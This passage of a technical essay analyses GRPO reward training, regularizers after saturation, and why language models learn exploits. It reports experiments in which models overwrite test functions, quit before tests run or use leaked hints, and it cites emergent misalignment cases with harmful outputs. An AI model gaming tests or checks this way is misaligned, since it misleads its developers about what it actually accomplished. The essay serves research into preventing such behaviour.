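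Training on some problems can change a model's behavior on others that give no training signal. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) reports that a model's success rate rose from 44 to 74 percent on the software tasks it trained on and from 44 to 77 percent on software tasks left out of training. An exploit that training reinforces on unsolved problems could spread in the same way to problems where it earns no extra reward.

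Dividing by σ removes the scale of the rewards. If seven responses score 1.00 and one scores 0.99, the standardized rewards are again +0.38 and −2.65. If seven correct programs score 0.99 and an exploit scores 1.00, the exploit's standardized reward is +2.65. A tiny reward advantage can therefore push the policy toward an exploit as strongly as a large one. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses in a group, the division keeps only which response scored higher.

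Implementations usually add a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, which limits the effect for extremely small gaps. With a constant of 0.0001, a gap of 0.01 still pushes at about 97 percent of full strength, while a gap of 0.0001 pushes at about 25 percent. The problem matters for reward models and for rewards that add a small bonus for length or style, but it doesn't arise if every reward is exactly 1 or 0.

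For a group with right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick found that the whole update equals σ times the difference between the average direction that makes the successes more likely and the average direction that makes the failures more likely. Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without the division by σ, the factor is σ² instead. For a group with seven successes out of eight, the factor is 0.33 with the division and 0.11 without it. For an even split, the factors are 0.5 and 0.25.

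In these figures, the division narrows the difference between groups, but the update for the whole group is still largest for an even split. The division is commonly described as having a stronger effect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reward training, says the formula "shouts loudest" about almost decided prompts and "nearly whispers" about contested ones. That is true only of individual standardized rewards, which are larger in a seven-to-one group than in an evenly split one.

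The contrast is much greater when the gaps between rewards are tiny. With seven rewards of 1.00 and one of 0.99, the factor falls to about 0.001 without the division but stays at 0.33 with it, which is about 300 times as large.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, because the division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. DAPO keeps the division and discards unanimous groups. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that omitting the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses when a reward model supplied noisy scores, but made little difference when the reward came from a reliable check of the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) also omitted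 it, after its own comparison showed slightly better results that way.

The division does speed up learning on hard problems, because it gives extra weight to rare successes. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 problems, the average success rate on the quarter that was hardest at the start reached 99 percent with the division and 88 percent without it. But the extra weight would speed up learning of a rare exploit on those problems just as much.

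Dropping the division weakens the push from a small exploit advantage but doesn't reverse it. This helps only if other prompts in the batch have larger reward differences, because if all the differences were tiny, Adam's rescaling of gradients would enlarge the update again.

### Exploits that training never finds

Several recent experiments show that a large exploit advantage isn't enough. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle: combine given numbers to reach a target. The models could edit both the file with their answer and the file with the test, so they could earn the reward by solving the puzzle, weakening the test or making the puzzle easier. The researchers separately recorded whether each answer solved the original puzzle, but didn't use this in training.

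Of eight models trained with rewards alone, only two learned to exploit the test or the puzzle. The other six got better at the puzzles. The team then repeated the training on those six, but first had them imitate about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. The team had kept only solutions that passed the test, and about 1.2 percent of those passed by using an exploit.

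This small share was enough to change the outcome for most of the larger models. They almost never used exploits at the start of reward training but learned to within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended with exploit rates above 96 percent. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero despite the same preparation, and two smaller models stayed below 20 percent.

The researchers then removed the exploits from the worked solutions and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again. It used almost no exploits throughout reward training and solved about 78 percent of the puzzles by the end. That left a slack of about 0.22, all of which the exploit would have earned. The exploit was available in both runs, but they differed in whether the model started with some tendency to try it.

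In another test on three small models, the team fixed the number of worked solutions at 2,000 and varied the share that contained exploits. The exploits took over earlier with a share of 10 or 20 percent than with 5 percent. The factor q predicts this, because a policy that tries an exploit more often gets a stronger push toward it.

Penalties also worked as the exploit advantage would suggest. When the researchers deducted between 0.25 and 0.75 points for each exploit, the contaminated model's exploit rate fell below 20 percent, and larger penalties reduced it further. With the smallest penalty, an exploit still earned 0.75 points, which is far more than a failed attempt but slightly less than the average of 0.78 points per puzzle that a model earns by solving 78 percent of them honestly.

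Other experiments vary how hard the loophole is to find. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a model could earn reward on mathematics problems by using a hint in the prompt that gave away the answer. When the hint was direct, the model reached nearly full reward within a few training steps. When decoding the hint required one, two or three steps, the model took progressively longer. All the runs ended near full reward, so making the loophole harder to find delayed the exploit but did not prevent it.

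In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) observed a model trying an exploit, giving it up and returning to it. They used GRPO to train two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on programming problems from LeetCode. Code that ran earned a reward of 0.5, and code that passed all the tests earned another 3. The models could also overwrite the test function, although nobody told them they could.

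In the first ten steps or so, many responses replaced the tests with ones that the model's own program couldn't pass. These attempts earned little reward, and the models turned to solving the problems instead. Around step 25, they began replacing the tests with ones that couldn't fail, and this approach soon dominated. The pattern appeared with five random seeds for each model.

The models had a lot of reward left to gain throughout the early phase because they solved few of these problems. The first version of the exploit offered too small an advantage to persist, while the second earned nearly all the available reward once the models sampled it. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts between the two versions taught the models what kind of output passes, which made the second version easier to find. Their data fit this explanation but don't test it separately.

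By the end of training, Phi-4-mini exploited the tests in 99.9 percent of its responses and Llama in 78.9 percent. Both had lost much of their ability to program. Without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved only 1.2 percent of new LeetCode problems, compared with 15.2 percent for a copy trained without the loophole. The model had come to use the exploit even on problems it could otherwise have solved, where the exploit gained no reward.

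### Easier and harder tasks

If the pull toward exploits depends on how much reward is left to gain, exploits should become less common when a model can earn more of the reward honestly. Wu and Tang replaced their medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly and never returned to the exploit. Llama, which solved fewer of the easier problems, still returned to it.

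They also limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update, trying limits from 50 down to 10 out of 256 responses. The lower the limit, the sooner both models began using the exploit. The limit only weakens the reinforcement of honest success and leaves the rewards and the initial slack unchanged, so the result shows that honest solutions and exploits compete for the same updates. Slack alone doesn't capture this competition.

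Suppose that in a group of eight responses, one is an honest success, one is an exploit and six fail. The two rewarded responses each get +1.73, and the failures each get −0.58. The update favours the honest success and the exploit equally, but an exploit that works on every problem helps with all of them at once, while a correct solution to one hard problem may help little with the next.

Wong and colleagues ran a larger comparison with Qwen3-4B on similar LeetCode problems, again with a test function that the model could overwrite. They prepared three training sets of the same size, of which the model solved 20, 38 and 49 percent before training. They ran each setting ten times, for 400 steps per run. They counted a run as exploiting if exploits came to outnumber correct responses.

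All ten runs on the hardest set ended up exploiting the loophole, compared with six of the ten on the easiest set, where the exploit took over about 70 steps later on average. The delay is the firmer result, because with so few runs, a difference in counts this large would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. Models trained on the easiest set also solved about 4 percentage points more problems after training, with the loophole closed.

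The researchers then doubled the length of the runs on the easiest set to 800 steps. The exploit rate and the success rate changed little, and few of the remaining runs began to use the exploit, although the loophole was still open. This is some of the most direct evidence against the idea that long enough training will lead a model to exploit every loophole. However, it comes from a single small model, and a rarer exploit could still turn up in a much longer run.

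Evaluations of finished models support the same conclusion but provide less evidence about the cause. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models released in 2024 and 2025 on multi-step computer tasks, such as processing data and analysing logs. The tasks allowed shortcuts such as reading leftover files that contained the answers or making up intermediate results. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9 percent.

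The two DeepSeek models share the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, while V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples. The gap in how often the two models take shortcuts is too large to be chance and appears in all four types of task. But all of their later training differs, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from rewards. Two Claude models, whose training also included reinforcement learning, took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, so such training doesn't always lead to shortcuts.

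Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts available. Honest solutions to these took a median of 23 actions instead of 12. All 13 models took shortcuts more often on the harder versions, with the rate rising from 13.9 to 22.3 percent for R1-Zero and from 0 to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found a similar rise in most of the five models it tested when puzzles such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi were harder.

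The models aren't being trained during these tests, so reward can't be pushing them toward exploits then. They more likely learned earlier to try a shortcut when an honest solution would be long or likely to fail. That would fit with training in which exploits increased reward mostly on problems the models couldn't solve.

The most direct test of slack would train a model on problems it already solves every time, leave open a loophole that it sometimes tries, and check whether the exploit spreads. None of these experiments does that. Even on the easiest problem set that Wong and colleagues used, the model earned only about half the reward at the start. The experiments show that exploits become rarer and take over more slowly as honest reward becomes easier to earn. They don't test whether reward stops spreading exploits when slack reaches zero, a prediction that still rests on the arithmetic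 of the update.

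## What moves a policy after its training reward saturates

Once all the sampled answers to a problem earn full reward, only the parts of the training recipe other than the reward can still change the policy. Recipes for language models often include weight decay, a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. These regularizers pull the policy toward different endpoints.

### Where each regularizer leads

Weight decay shrinks the weights, as in the grokking experiments, by multiplying each one by 1 − ηλ at every update, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. But reinforcement learning on language models often uses a tiny learning rate. With η = 0.000001 and λ = 0.01, weight decay alone would shrink a weight by 0.016 percent over 16,000 updates. In Nanda and colleagues' arithmetic networks, it shrank weights by about six times as much in a single step.

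A *KL penalty* lowers the score of a policy whose output probabilities have moved away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If π(y) is the probability that the policy produces a response y, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, the penalty is β times

KL = the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own responses.

This average is zero when the two models assign every response the same probability. If every response the policy produces is twice as likely as under the reference model, the average is ln 2, or about 0.69. The penalty pushes the policy back toward the reference model's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour includes an exploit.

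An *entropy bonus* raises the score of a policy with varied outputs. If p stands for the probability of each possible next token, the bonus is c times

H = −Σ p ln p,

averaged over the tokens in the response. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39. If one of them has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is only 0.17. With nothing to oppose it, the bonus leads toward random text.

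The earlier policy with two options shows how these forces combine. With both terms added, the gradient for z, the number that sets the exploit's probability q, becomes

q(1 − q) × [(r_E − r_H) − β(z − z_ref) − cz],

where r_E and r_H are the average rewards of the exploit and the honest attempt, and z_ref is the reference model's value of z. If both options earn the same reward, the KL penalty pulls z toward z_ref and the entropy bonus pulls it toward zero, where the policy uses each option half the time.

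Suppose β and c are both 0.001 and the reference model uses the exploit once in 1,000 responses. The two forces then balance at half of z_ref, where the policy uses the exploit in about 3 percent of responses. An exploit that earns no more reward than the honest attempt can therefore become 30 times as common. But if the exploit earns 0.01 more, the balance shifts to 82 percent of responses. At these strengths, the two terms matter mainly when the rewards are almost equal.

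Of weight decay, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, only weight decay resembles the pressure in grokking. The other two depend only on the policy's output probabilities, so they can't favour the smaller of two weight settings that produce the same outputs. The KL penalty also limits drift by pulling the policy back toward where it started.

Developers add an entropy bonus because reward training tends to make outputs less varied. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) reports that reinforcing correct answers mostly lowers entropy, penalizing wrong ones mostly raises it, and GRPO, which does both, tends to lower it. Another remedy is to loosen GRPO's limit on how much a single update can raise a token's probability, which is normally about 20 percent. When *Learning on the Job* (2025) raised this limit to 28 percent for a model learning to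 program, entropy stopped falling and test accuracy improved greatly.

### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a small mathematical language model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single repeated problem. The problem concerns the pressure of wind on a sail, and its last step is to find the cube root of 2,048. Before training, the model already answered 12.7 or 12.70, which is correct to one decimal place, in 57.8 percent of 128 attempts. The answer in the key was 12.8, which the model gave in only 6.3 percent of attempts, so it had to learn a slightly wrong answer to earn the reward.

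Each training step drew 1,024 responses, in 128 groups of eight, and made eight updates. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus each had a strength of 0.001, and weight decay and the learning rate had the tiny values given above.

In two separate runs, training accuracy saturated before step 100, but the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose afterward. It rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 in the first run, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 in the second, which trained on a geometry problem about a circle. Wang and colleagues call this *post-saturation generalization*.

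Training on the circle problem alone raised the average score from 17.6 to 35.7 percent, almost the same as the 35.9 percent from training on 1,209 problems. In the larger run, test scores improved little after step 1,000, although training accuracy had still not saturated by step 2,000. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also found that held-out accuracy leveled off before training accuracy did, in a larger model trained on a standard set of competition problems. After the fifth pass through the data, success on the training problems rose from 69 to 77 percent while accuracy on held-out problems stayed at about 72 percent.

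Late improvement also depended on the model. Almost all of the team's runs with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct began to get worse before step 200. Another small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, got worse after about 100 steps on the sail problem but kept improving for longer when it trained on four or 16 problems.

### What happens when parts of the recipe are missing

Wang and colleagues then trained on the sail problem with different parts of the recipe switched off. The part they call the policy loss is the one that depends on the reward. MATH500 is a benchmark of 500 competition problems.

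| Parts of the recipe in use | Best MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8 |
| Weight decay and KL penalty | 39.0 |
| Entropy bonus | 63.4 |
| Policy loss | 71.8 |
| Policy loss and weight decay | 71.4 |
| Policy loss, weight decay and KL penalty | 70.8 |
| All four | 74.8 |
| Policy loss and entropy bonus | 75.6 |

Weight decay and the KL penalty without the policy loss did no better than no training at all. (The model scored 36.0 as downloaded. Saving it in a different number format was enough to raise that to 39.6.)

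The score of 63.4 for the entropy bonus alone is surprising, because that run never used the answer to the problem. The score peaked briefly at step 20, then fell to zero as the model's outputs became random. The team suspects that the bonus helped with formatting. Before training, only 60 percent of the model's MATH500 responses put the final answer in the required box, and about 40 percent fell into endless repetition. When the team rewarded the model for giving an answer in the right format, correct or not, it reached 65.4. With the ordinary reward for a correct answer, it reached 72.8 at the checkpoint with the best overall average, so better formatting could account for most of the total gain.

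The team also changed the answer key and found that learning to earn the reward with a wrong answer did more harm than never earning it. When the required answer was a number the model never produced, its best score was 64.4, about the same as with the entropy bonus alone. When the required answer was 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave, training accuracy saturated and the best score was only 57.0.

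### Whether the late improvement is grokking

Wang and colleagues conclude that the improvement they saw was not grokking, because the policy loss produced most of it and weight decay made no significant difference. At 0.016 percent over the whole run, weight decay could hardly have had any effect, so they are right that it didn't cause the improvement. But Prieto's team showed that networks can also grok without weight decay, so this doesn't settle whether the improvement was grokking.

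The table doesn't settle it either, because it gives the best score from each run, and most of that score came from before saturation. In a run with the full recipe, the model's MATH500 score rose from 36.0 at the start to 69.8 at step 60, then to 70.4 at step 500, 72.2 at step 1,300 and 74.0 at step 1,860. About 34 of the 38 points gained therefore came before training accuracy had saturated, and only the last few came late enough to resemble grokking.

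Those last points are also hard to measure. A score on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points, and picking the best of up to 100 saved checkpoints tends to inflate the score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found that Qwen2.5 models could often answer MATH-500 questions after seeing only part of the question, which suggests that they had met the benchmark during pretraining. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better recall.

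Better formatting doesn't explain the late rise, because the share of MATH500 responses with a boxed answer fell slightly, from 97.4 percent at step 60 to 94.2 percent at step 1,860. Chance is also a less likely explanation, because the 9.9-point rise with the circle problem is an average over six benchmarks.

The best clue to the cause comes from comparing whole training curves for the sail problem. Without the entropy bonus, the average score improved little after about step 150. Adding the bonus raised the average by 2.3 points. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, which makes training responses more random, added another 0.8 points.

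The policy loss thus explains most of the total improvement, but the improvement after saturation depended largely on a regularizer. That later improvement is therefore closer to grokking than Wang and colleagues' conclusion suggests. The main difference is that weight decay can move a network along the zero-loss set without help from the primary objective, whereas the entropy bonus alone ruined the model.

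### How exploration brings back a reward signal

The policy most likely keeps moving because exploration makes the model fail occasionally, and each failure lets the reward produce a small gradient again. Wang and colleagues suggest this explanation in an appendix, where they put training accuracy after saturation between 99 and 100 percent.

Very few failures would be enough to keep moving the policy, because each step sampled the same problem 1,024 times. At a training accuracy of 99.5 percent, about five of the 128 groups in each step contain a failure. At 99.9 percent, about one group per step still does, and GRPO assigns a large negative advantage to a lone failure in a group of eight.

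*What Broke & Why* similarly distinguishes saturation, where rewards still vary within groups but their average is close to the ceiling, from collapse, where rewards within groups become identical early and the training signal disappears. It advises developers to stop at a saturated plateau because little is usually left to gain.

Wang and colleagues found that the gradient of the policy loss stayed above zero after step 100. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because they didn't test the entropy bonus with the failures removed. They also don't know why correcting mistakes on one familiar problem should help with others. They conjecture that the bonus leads the model to try new ways of solving the problem, and the reward discourages those that end in a wrong answer.

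*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a near-replication that trained the same model on eight problems with the same KL penalty but no entropy bonus. The model's MATH500 score had risen by 29.7 points when its reward saturated at step 302, and its best later score was only 1.5 points higher. Such a small gain would be expected if late improvement needs an entropy bonus, but training continued for only about 200 updates after saturation, whereas Wang and colleagues' model was trained for more than 11,000 updates between steps 100 and 1,540.

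Varied outputs alone don't seem to be enough. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached saturation by step 55 and kept its responses more varied than those of the Qwen models, but it improved much less on the benchmarks. According to a language model judge, many of Llama's correct answers followed reasoning that didn't support them. When the team put wrong answers in the key for up to 90 percent of the problems, Llama's training reward rose almost as quickly as before. The model had apparently memorized the answers, a kind of exploit.

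Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deliberately added failures in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*. They collected 2,147 problems that a model solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. Ordinary training on these problems raised the model's average score on five benchmarks by only 0.1 points, from 40.6 to 40.7. They then had the model continue from part of one failed attempt at each problem, cut at a point where it recovered about half the time. This raised the failure rate from a few percent to about 50 percent. Training on these continuations brought the average to 44.5, slightly more than the 44.0 from training on an equal number of new problems of medium difficulty.

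The model became better at recovering from a bad start, but it gained slightly less than before from a correct start because it was more likely to abandon sound reasoning. The improvement in recovery levelled off, but collecting new failures from the improved model led to further gains.

*Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of failure. The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen3 only on problems the model had solved in all eight attempts, and measured the average score on eight benchmarks.

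| Training on saturated problems | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Higher temperature | 29.7 | 38.1 |
| Correct solutions with the final answer changed to a wrong one | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Wrong solutions that the model writes on request | 31.5 | 41.2 |

Ordinary GRPO still helped the larger model, probably because a model that solves a problem eight times out of eight may still fail it sometimes. A problem it solves 95 percent of the time would pass this filter about two times in three.

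Both kinds of wrong solution restored a difference in reward within the group, but only the ones the model wrote from scratch helped both models. Changing the final answer of a correct solution penalizes sound reasoning, and both models ended up worse than with ordinary GRPO. A higher temperature helped one model and slightly hurt the other. The results support the view that failures can restart learning after saturation, but they also show that the benefit depends on what the failures contain and that exploration doesn't guarantee useful ones.

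### Drift that the reward does not correct

At step 1,860, the model trained on the sail problem still got the required answer, but it mixed the calculation with long stretches of gibberish in several languages. Wang and colleagues date this change to after step 1,400, and to after step 1,800 for the circle problem. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the gibberish did not lower it.

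The model's answers to test problems stayed readable, and it scored 74 percent on MATH500. But the team generated those answers by always taking the most likely token, which hides some of the randomness that an entropy bonus adds.

A short calculation shows why the bonus could have this effect even with a KL penalty in place. Suppose all responses earn the same reward, and consider one token at a time, ignoring its effect on later tokens. The probabilities that best balance the two terms are then proportional to

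π_ref^(β/(β + c)).

When β equals c, as in this experiment, each token's probability at the balance is proportional to the square root of its probability under the reference model. This makes rare tokens much more likely. If the reference model gives one sensible token a probability of 99.9 percent and 100,000 others share the remaining 0.1 percent equally, the sensible token falls to about 9 percent at the balance and the others rise to 91 percent. The reward prevents this for tokens that the model needs to reach the right answer, but not for the rest of the text. Training may never reach this balance, but it would drift in that direction. The gibberish fits this prediction, although the team didn't test whether a stronger KL penalty would prevent it.

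Exploration could affect exploits in a similar way. An exploit that always earns full reward would persist alongside honest solutions, just as the gibberish did, and could gain an advantage if it is less vulnerable to random mistakes. Suppose exploration gives each token a 0.01 percent chance of ruining the response. An honest solution of 500 tokens then fails about 4.9 percent of the time, while a stored answer of ten tokens fails 0.1 percent of the time. Both would earn full reward without exploration, but with it the stored answer earns about 0.05 more on average.

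None of these experiments tests this possibility, and the sail problem doesn't support it. The model's responses to that problem became much longer after about step 1,300, even though a short response with the required answer would have earned the same reward.

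## When an exploit is also the simpler policy

If an exploit earns more reward than the intended policy, the reward itself pushes the policy toward it. A regularizer can push in the same direction when the exploit earns nothing extra, but only under three conditions:

1. The exploit earns as much training reward as the intended policy, or almost as much.
2. The exploit costs less under the regularizer in use.
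3. A path leads from the intended policy to the exploit along which the policy loses little or no reward.

### A worked example

Developers often fine-tune a language model by freezing its weights and training an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that they add to the original ones. The adapter's norm is then a rough measure of how much training has changed the model, and weight decay shrinks only the adapter.

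In a made-up example, an adapter needs a squared norm of 900 to make a model solve a set of programming problems, but only 100 to make it quit before the tests run. Both policies earn a reward of 1 on every problem. With λ = 0.0001, the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² is 0.045 for solving the problems and 0.005 for the exploit, so the exploit scores 0.04 higher once the penalty is subtracted from the reward.

Weight decay can favour an exploit with a slightly negative exploit advantage, but it can trade only a limited amount of loss for a smaller norm. In this case, the exploit can give up at most 0.04 in reward and still be preferred. An exploit that works on 97 percent of the problems earns 0.97 and comes out 0.01 ahead after weight decay is counted, while one that works on 95 percent falls 0.01 behind.

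A KL penalty could reverse the result. If the reference model uses the exploit once in 1,000 responses, a policy that always uses it has a KL of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, while one that never uses it has a KL close to zero. At β = 0.001, the exploit's extra penalty is about 0.007 and it still scores higher than the intended policy, but at β = 0.01 the extra penalty rises to about 0.069 and the intended policy scores higher.

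The comparison also leaves out how quickly each pressure acts. At the very low learning rates common in reinforcement learning, weight decay works so slowly that even a small difference in reward would usually change the policy much sooner.

The path matters because training changes the weights gradually. If both policies earn full reward on every problem, any mixture of the two does as well, so the reward puts no obstacle in the way. But the norm might. Suppose the two mechanisms use separate weights, their outputs add up, and the exploit supplies a share y of the total. If each mechanism multiplies two weights together, its squared norm is proportional to its strength, and the total is

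900(1 − y) + 100y.

This falls as soon as y rises above zero, so even a trace of the exploit would grow. If each mechanism multiplies three weights, the squared norm is proportional to the strength raised to the power 2/3, and the total becomes

900(1 − y)^(2/3) + 100y^(2/3).

This rises at first and starts to fall only when y passes about 0.14 percent. Weight decay would remove an exploit that supplies less than that share of the output, although a complete switch would reduce the norm by as much as before.

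Reward can also block the path to an exploit. In Wu and Tang's experiment, when the models first tried to replace the tests, they wrote tests that their own programs failed. A policy that already earned full reward would have had to lose some reward to pass through that stage.

### One general trick or many stored answers

Exploits differ in how their cost grows with the number of training problems. Suppose each stored answer adds 1 to the squared norm, while the other two costs stay as they were:

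| Training problems | Storing every answer | Quitting before the tests run | Solving the problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 900 |
| 500 | 500 | 100 | 900 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 900 |

With 50 problems, storing the answers is the simplest policy. Adding problems makes storing the answers more complex than solving the problems, but a trick that passes any test stays just as simple. A larger training set would therefore protect against stored answers but not against such a trick.

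Varma and colleagues' experiments support the claim about storage, at least in small networks. There is no comparable evidence for the general trick. The trick spread in the experiments with editable tests, but it also earned more reward than honest attempts, so those experiments can't show what a regularizer alone would have done.

Theory doesn't settle the matter either. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that a random search for weights that fit the data is more likely to find ones that correspond to a narrow network, which is closely related to a short program. Whether this bias extends to all short programs, and what it means for practical training methods, remains open. A bias toward simplicity can also do harm. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites several studies that attribute *shortcut learning* to it, in which a network relies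 on an easy feature that happens to predict the right answer in training.

A simple policy may win because of the reward signal rather than a regularizer. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) analyses a mathematical model in which reasoning is a series of random steps, and finds that reinforcement learning is biased toward easy reasoning. Where an easy and a hard line of reasoning diverge, the step along the easy one gets the larger advantage. Because this bias comes from the reward signal, it would remain with every regularizer switched off.

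### Agreeing with the user or judging the truth

"Agree with the user" looks like a simpler rule than "work out what is true" because it needs only the user's statement, but it rarely earns the same reward. Wong and colleagues' model learned to agree with patients because it wasn't good enough at diagnosis, even though correct diagnoses earned more reward.

A regularizer could tip training toward agreeing with users only if the users in the training data were right nearly all the time. If they are right in 98 percent of cases and a wrong answer gets no reward, always agreeing loses only 0.02 in average reward compared with perfect judgement. Weight decay could offset that loss, since it could make up 0.04 in the example above, but only if the saving in norm were equally large.

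An exploit that is short to describe in English may still not be the simpler policy for a particular model. A language model has already learned a great deal of medicine before fine-tuning, so it may need only a small adapter to use this knowledge. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives which solutions fine-tuning favours in simple linear networks. These solutions depend on what the network learned in pretraining in some cases but not others, according to the scale of the starting weights, including their relative scale across layers.

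No experiment seems to have tested this contrast with rewards held equal. The nearest evidence is in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), which describes fine-tuning eight models on each of 13 datasets and measuring changes in eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. Each change was expressed as a fraction of the largest increase still possible. After training on one set of flattering, agreeable answers, the average change was 0.33. So a habit of agreeing can spread to other behaviour, but the result doesn't show that agreeing requires a smaller norm than judging the truth.

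### Narrow and general misalignment

The best evidence concerns bad behavior that a model could learn either in general or only in some contexts. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called *emergent misalignment*. The training data directly reward the insecure code, so this isn't an exploit in the strict sense. But it raises the same question about simplicity, because a model could fit the data either by writing insecure code alone or by being harmful in general.

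*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner et al., 2026; first reported in 2025) compared the two solutions directly. A model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice in about 60 percent of its answers to medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general questions. Its answers included proposals to start a pyramid scheme or murder a husband.

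It was hard to train a model that misbehaved only on medical questions. The team mixed in good advice on other subjects, but the model still became broadly misaligned when just one sixth of the data was bad. The broad misalignment disappeared only when the data contained 12 times as much good advice as bad, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

The researchers succeeded by adding a KL penalty on questions about other subjects, with the original model as the reference. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. A model trained with a weaker penalty could also give no misaligned answers to those questions, but general misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up its adapter, so the penalty had only suppressed the misalignment.

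They then compared narrow and general solutions of the same form, using three kinds of adapter on a single layer. To measure efficiency, they multiplied each trained adapter by a range of factors and recorded the training loss at each resulting norm. To measure stability, they replaced an adapter x with

√(1 − ε²)x + εy,

where y is random noise perpendicular to x. If y is as long as x, this turns the adapter without changing its norm, by about 6 degrees when ε = 0.1.

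| | General solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest training loss | Lower | Higher |
| Norm at the lowest loss | Usually smaller | Usually larger |
| Rise in loss from the same noise | Smaller | Larger |
| KL from the original model | About twice as large | About half as large |

Finally, the team took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and continued training. They reverted to general misalignment.

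The table shows again that which solution is favoured depends on the regularizer. Weight decay would favour the general solution because it has a smaller norm, and noisy gradients might favour it because it is more stable. A KL penalty applied to all the model's answers would favour the narrow solution, because the general one had moved further from the original model even on medical questions.

### Why the reversion is not a clean case of drift

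The reversion resembles the slow drift in grokking, where a network leaves one solution for another with a smaller norm. But the general solution had a lower training loss as well as a smaller norm, so once the researchers removed the KL penalty, the gradient of the training loss could have moved the model there without weight decay. In reinforcement learning terms, the general solution had a positive exploit advantage.

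To isolate the regularizer's effect, an experiment would have to start from narrow and general solutions with equal training loss, then continue training with and without weight decay. If only the runs with weight decay reverted, the smaller norm would be the likely cause.

The reversion shows that ordinary training can get from the narrow solution to the general one, but not how the loss changes along the way. When a reader asked whether a low-loss path connects the two, Soligo answered that plots might follow. She also reported that training an adapter in layer 29, 30 or 31 of the model's 48 could produce a narrow solution without a KL penalty, though the resulting model gave little bad medical advice. The adapter's position therefore affects which solution training finds.

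Later work supports the importance of training loss. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that in most cases models became more generally misaligned as their loss on the narrow training data fell. They then looked for an exception by trying 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one dataset, but none gave a run with similar or lower loss and clearly better general behaviour. On the largest question sets, the biggest gap in that direction was about 1.5 to 4 points out of 100. The search covered only learning-rate schedules, so it could easily have missed a narrow solution of the kind a KL penalty finds.

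### The imperfect filter and other explanations

Oddly, a model that is harmful in general fits examples of bad medical advice better than a narrow model that gives bad advice only on medical questions. One of the researchers proposed that the narrow model needs an internal filter for "only if the question is medical", and that the filter sometimes fails. Logarithmic loss penalizes large errors heavily, so a few failures could outweigh better performance on all the other examples.

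Suppose the narrow model gives the bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.9 when its filter works and 0.01 when it fails, while the general model always gives it 0.8. The general model's loss is 0.22. If the filter fails 5 percent of the time, the narrow model's average loss is

0.95 × 0.105 + 0.05 × 4.605 = 0.33.

The narrow model is better on 95 percent of the examples but has a higher average loss. Its average loss would be lower only if the filter failed less than about 2.6 percent of the time.

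One objection is that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions. All the training questions were medical, so a filter could treat every doubtful case as medical without raising the loss. A filter that is somewhat too broad might produce bad advice about diet or exercise, but it wouldn't make a model say it wants to invite Hitler to dinner. The researcher who proposed the explanation agreed that the team had not yet tested it.

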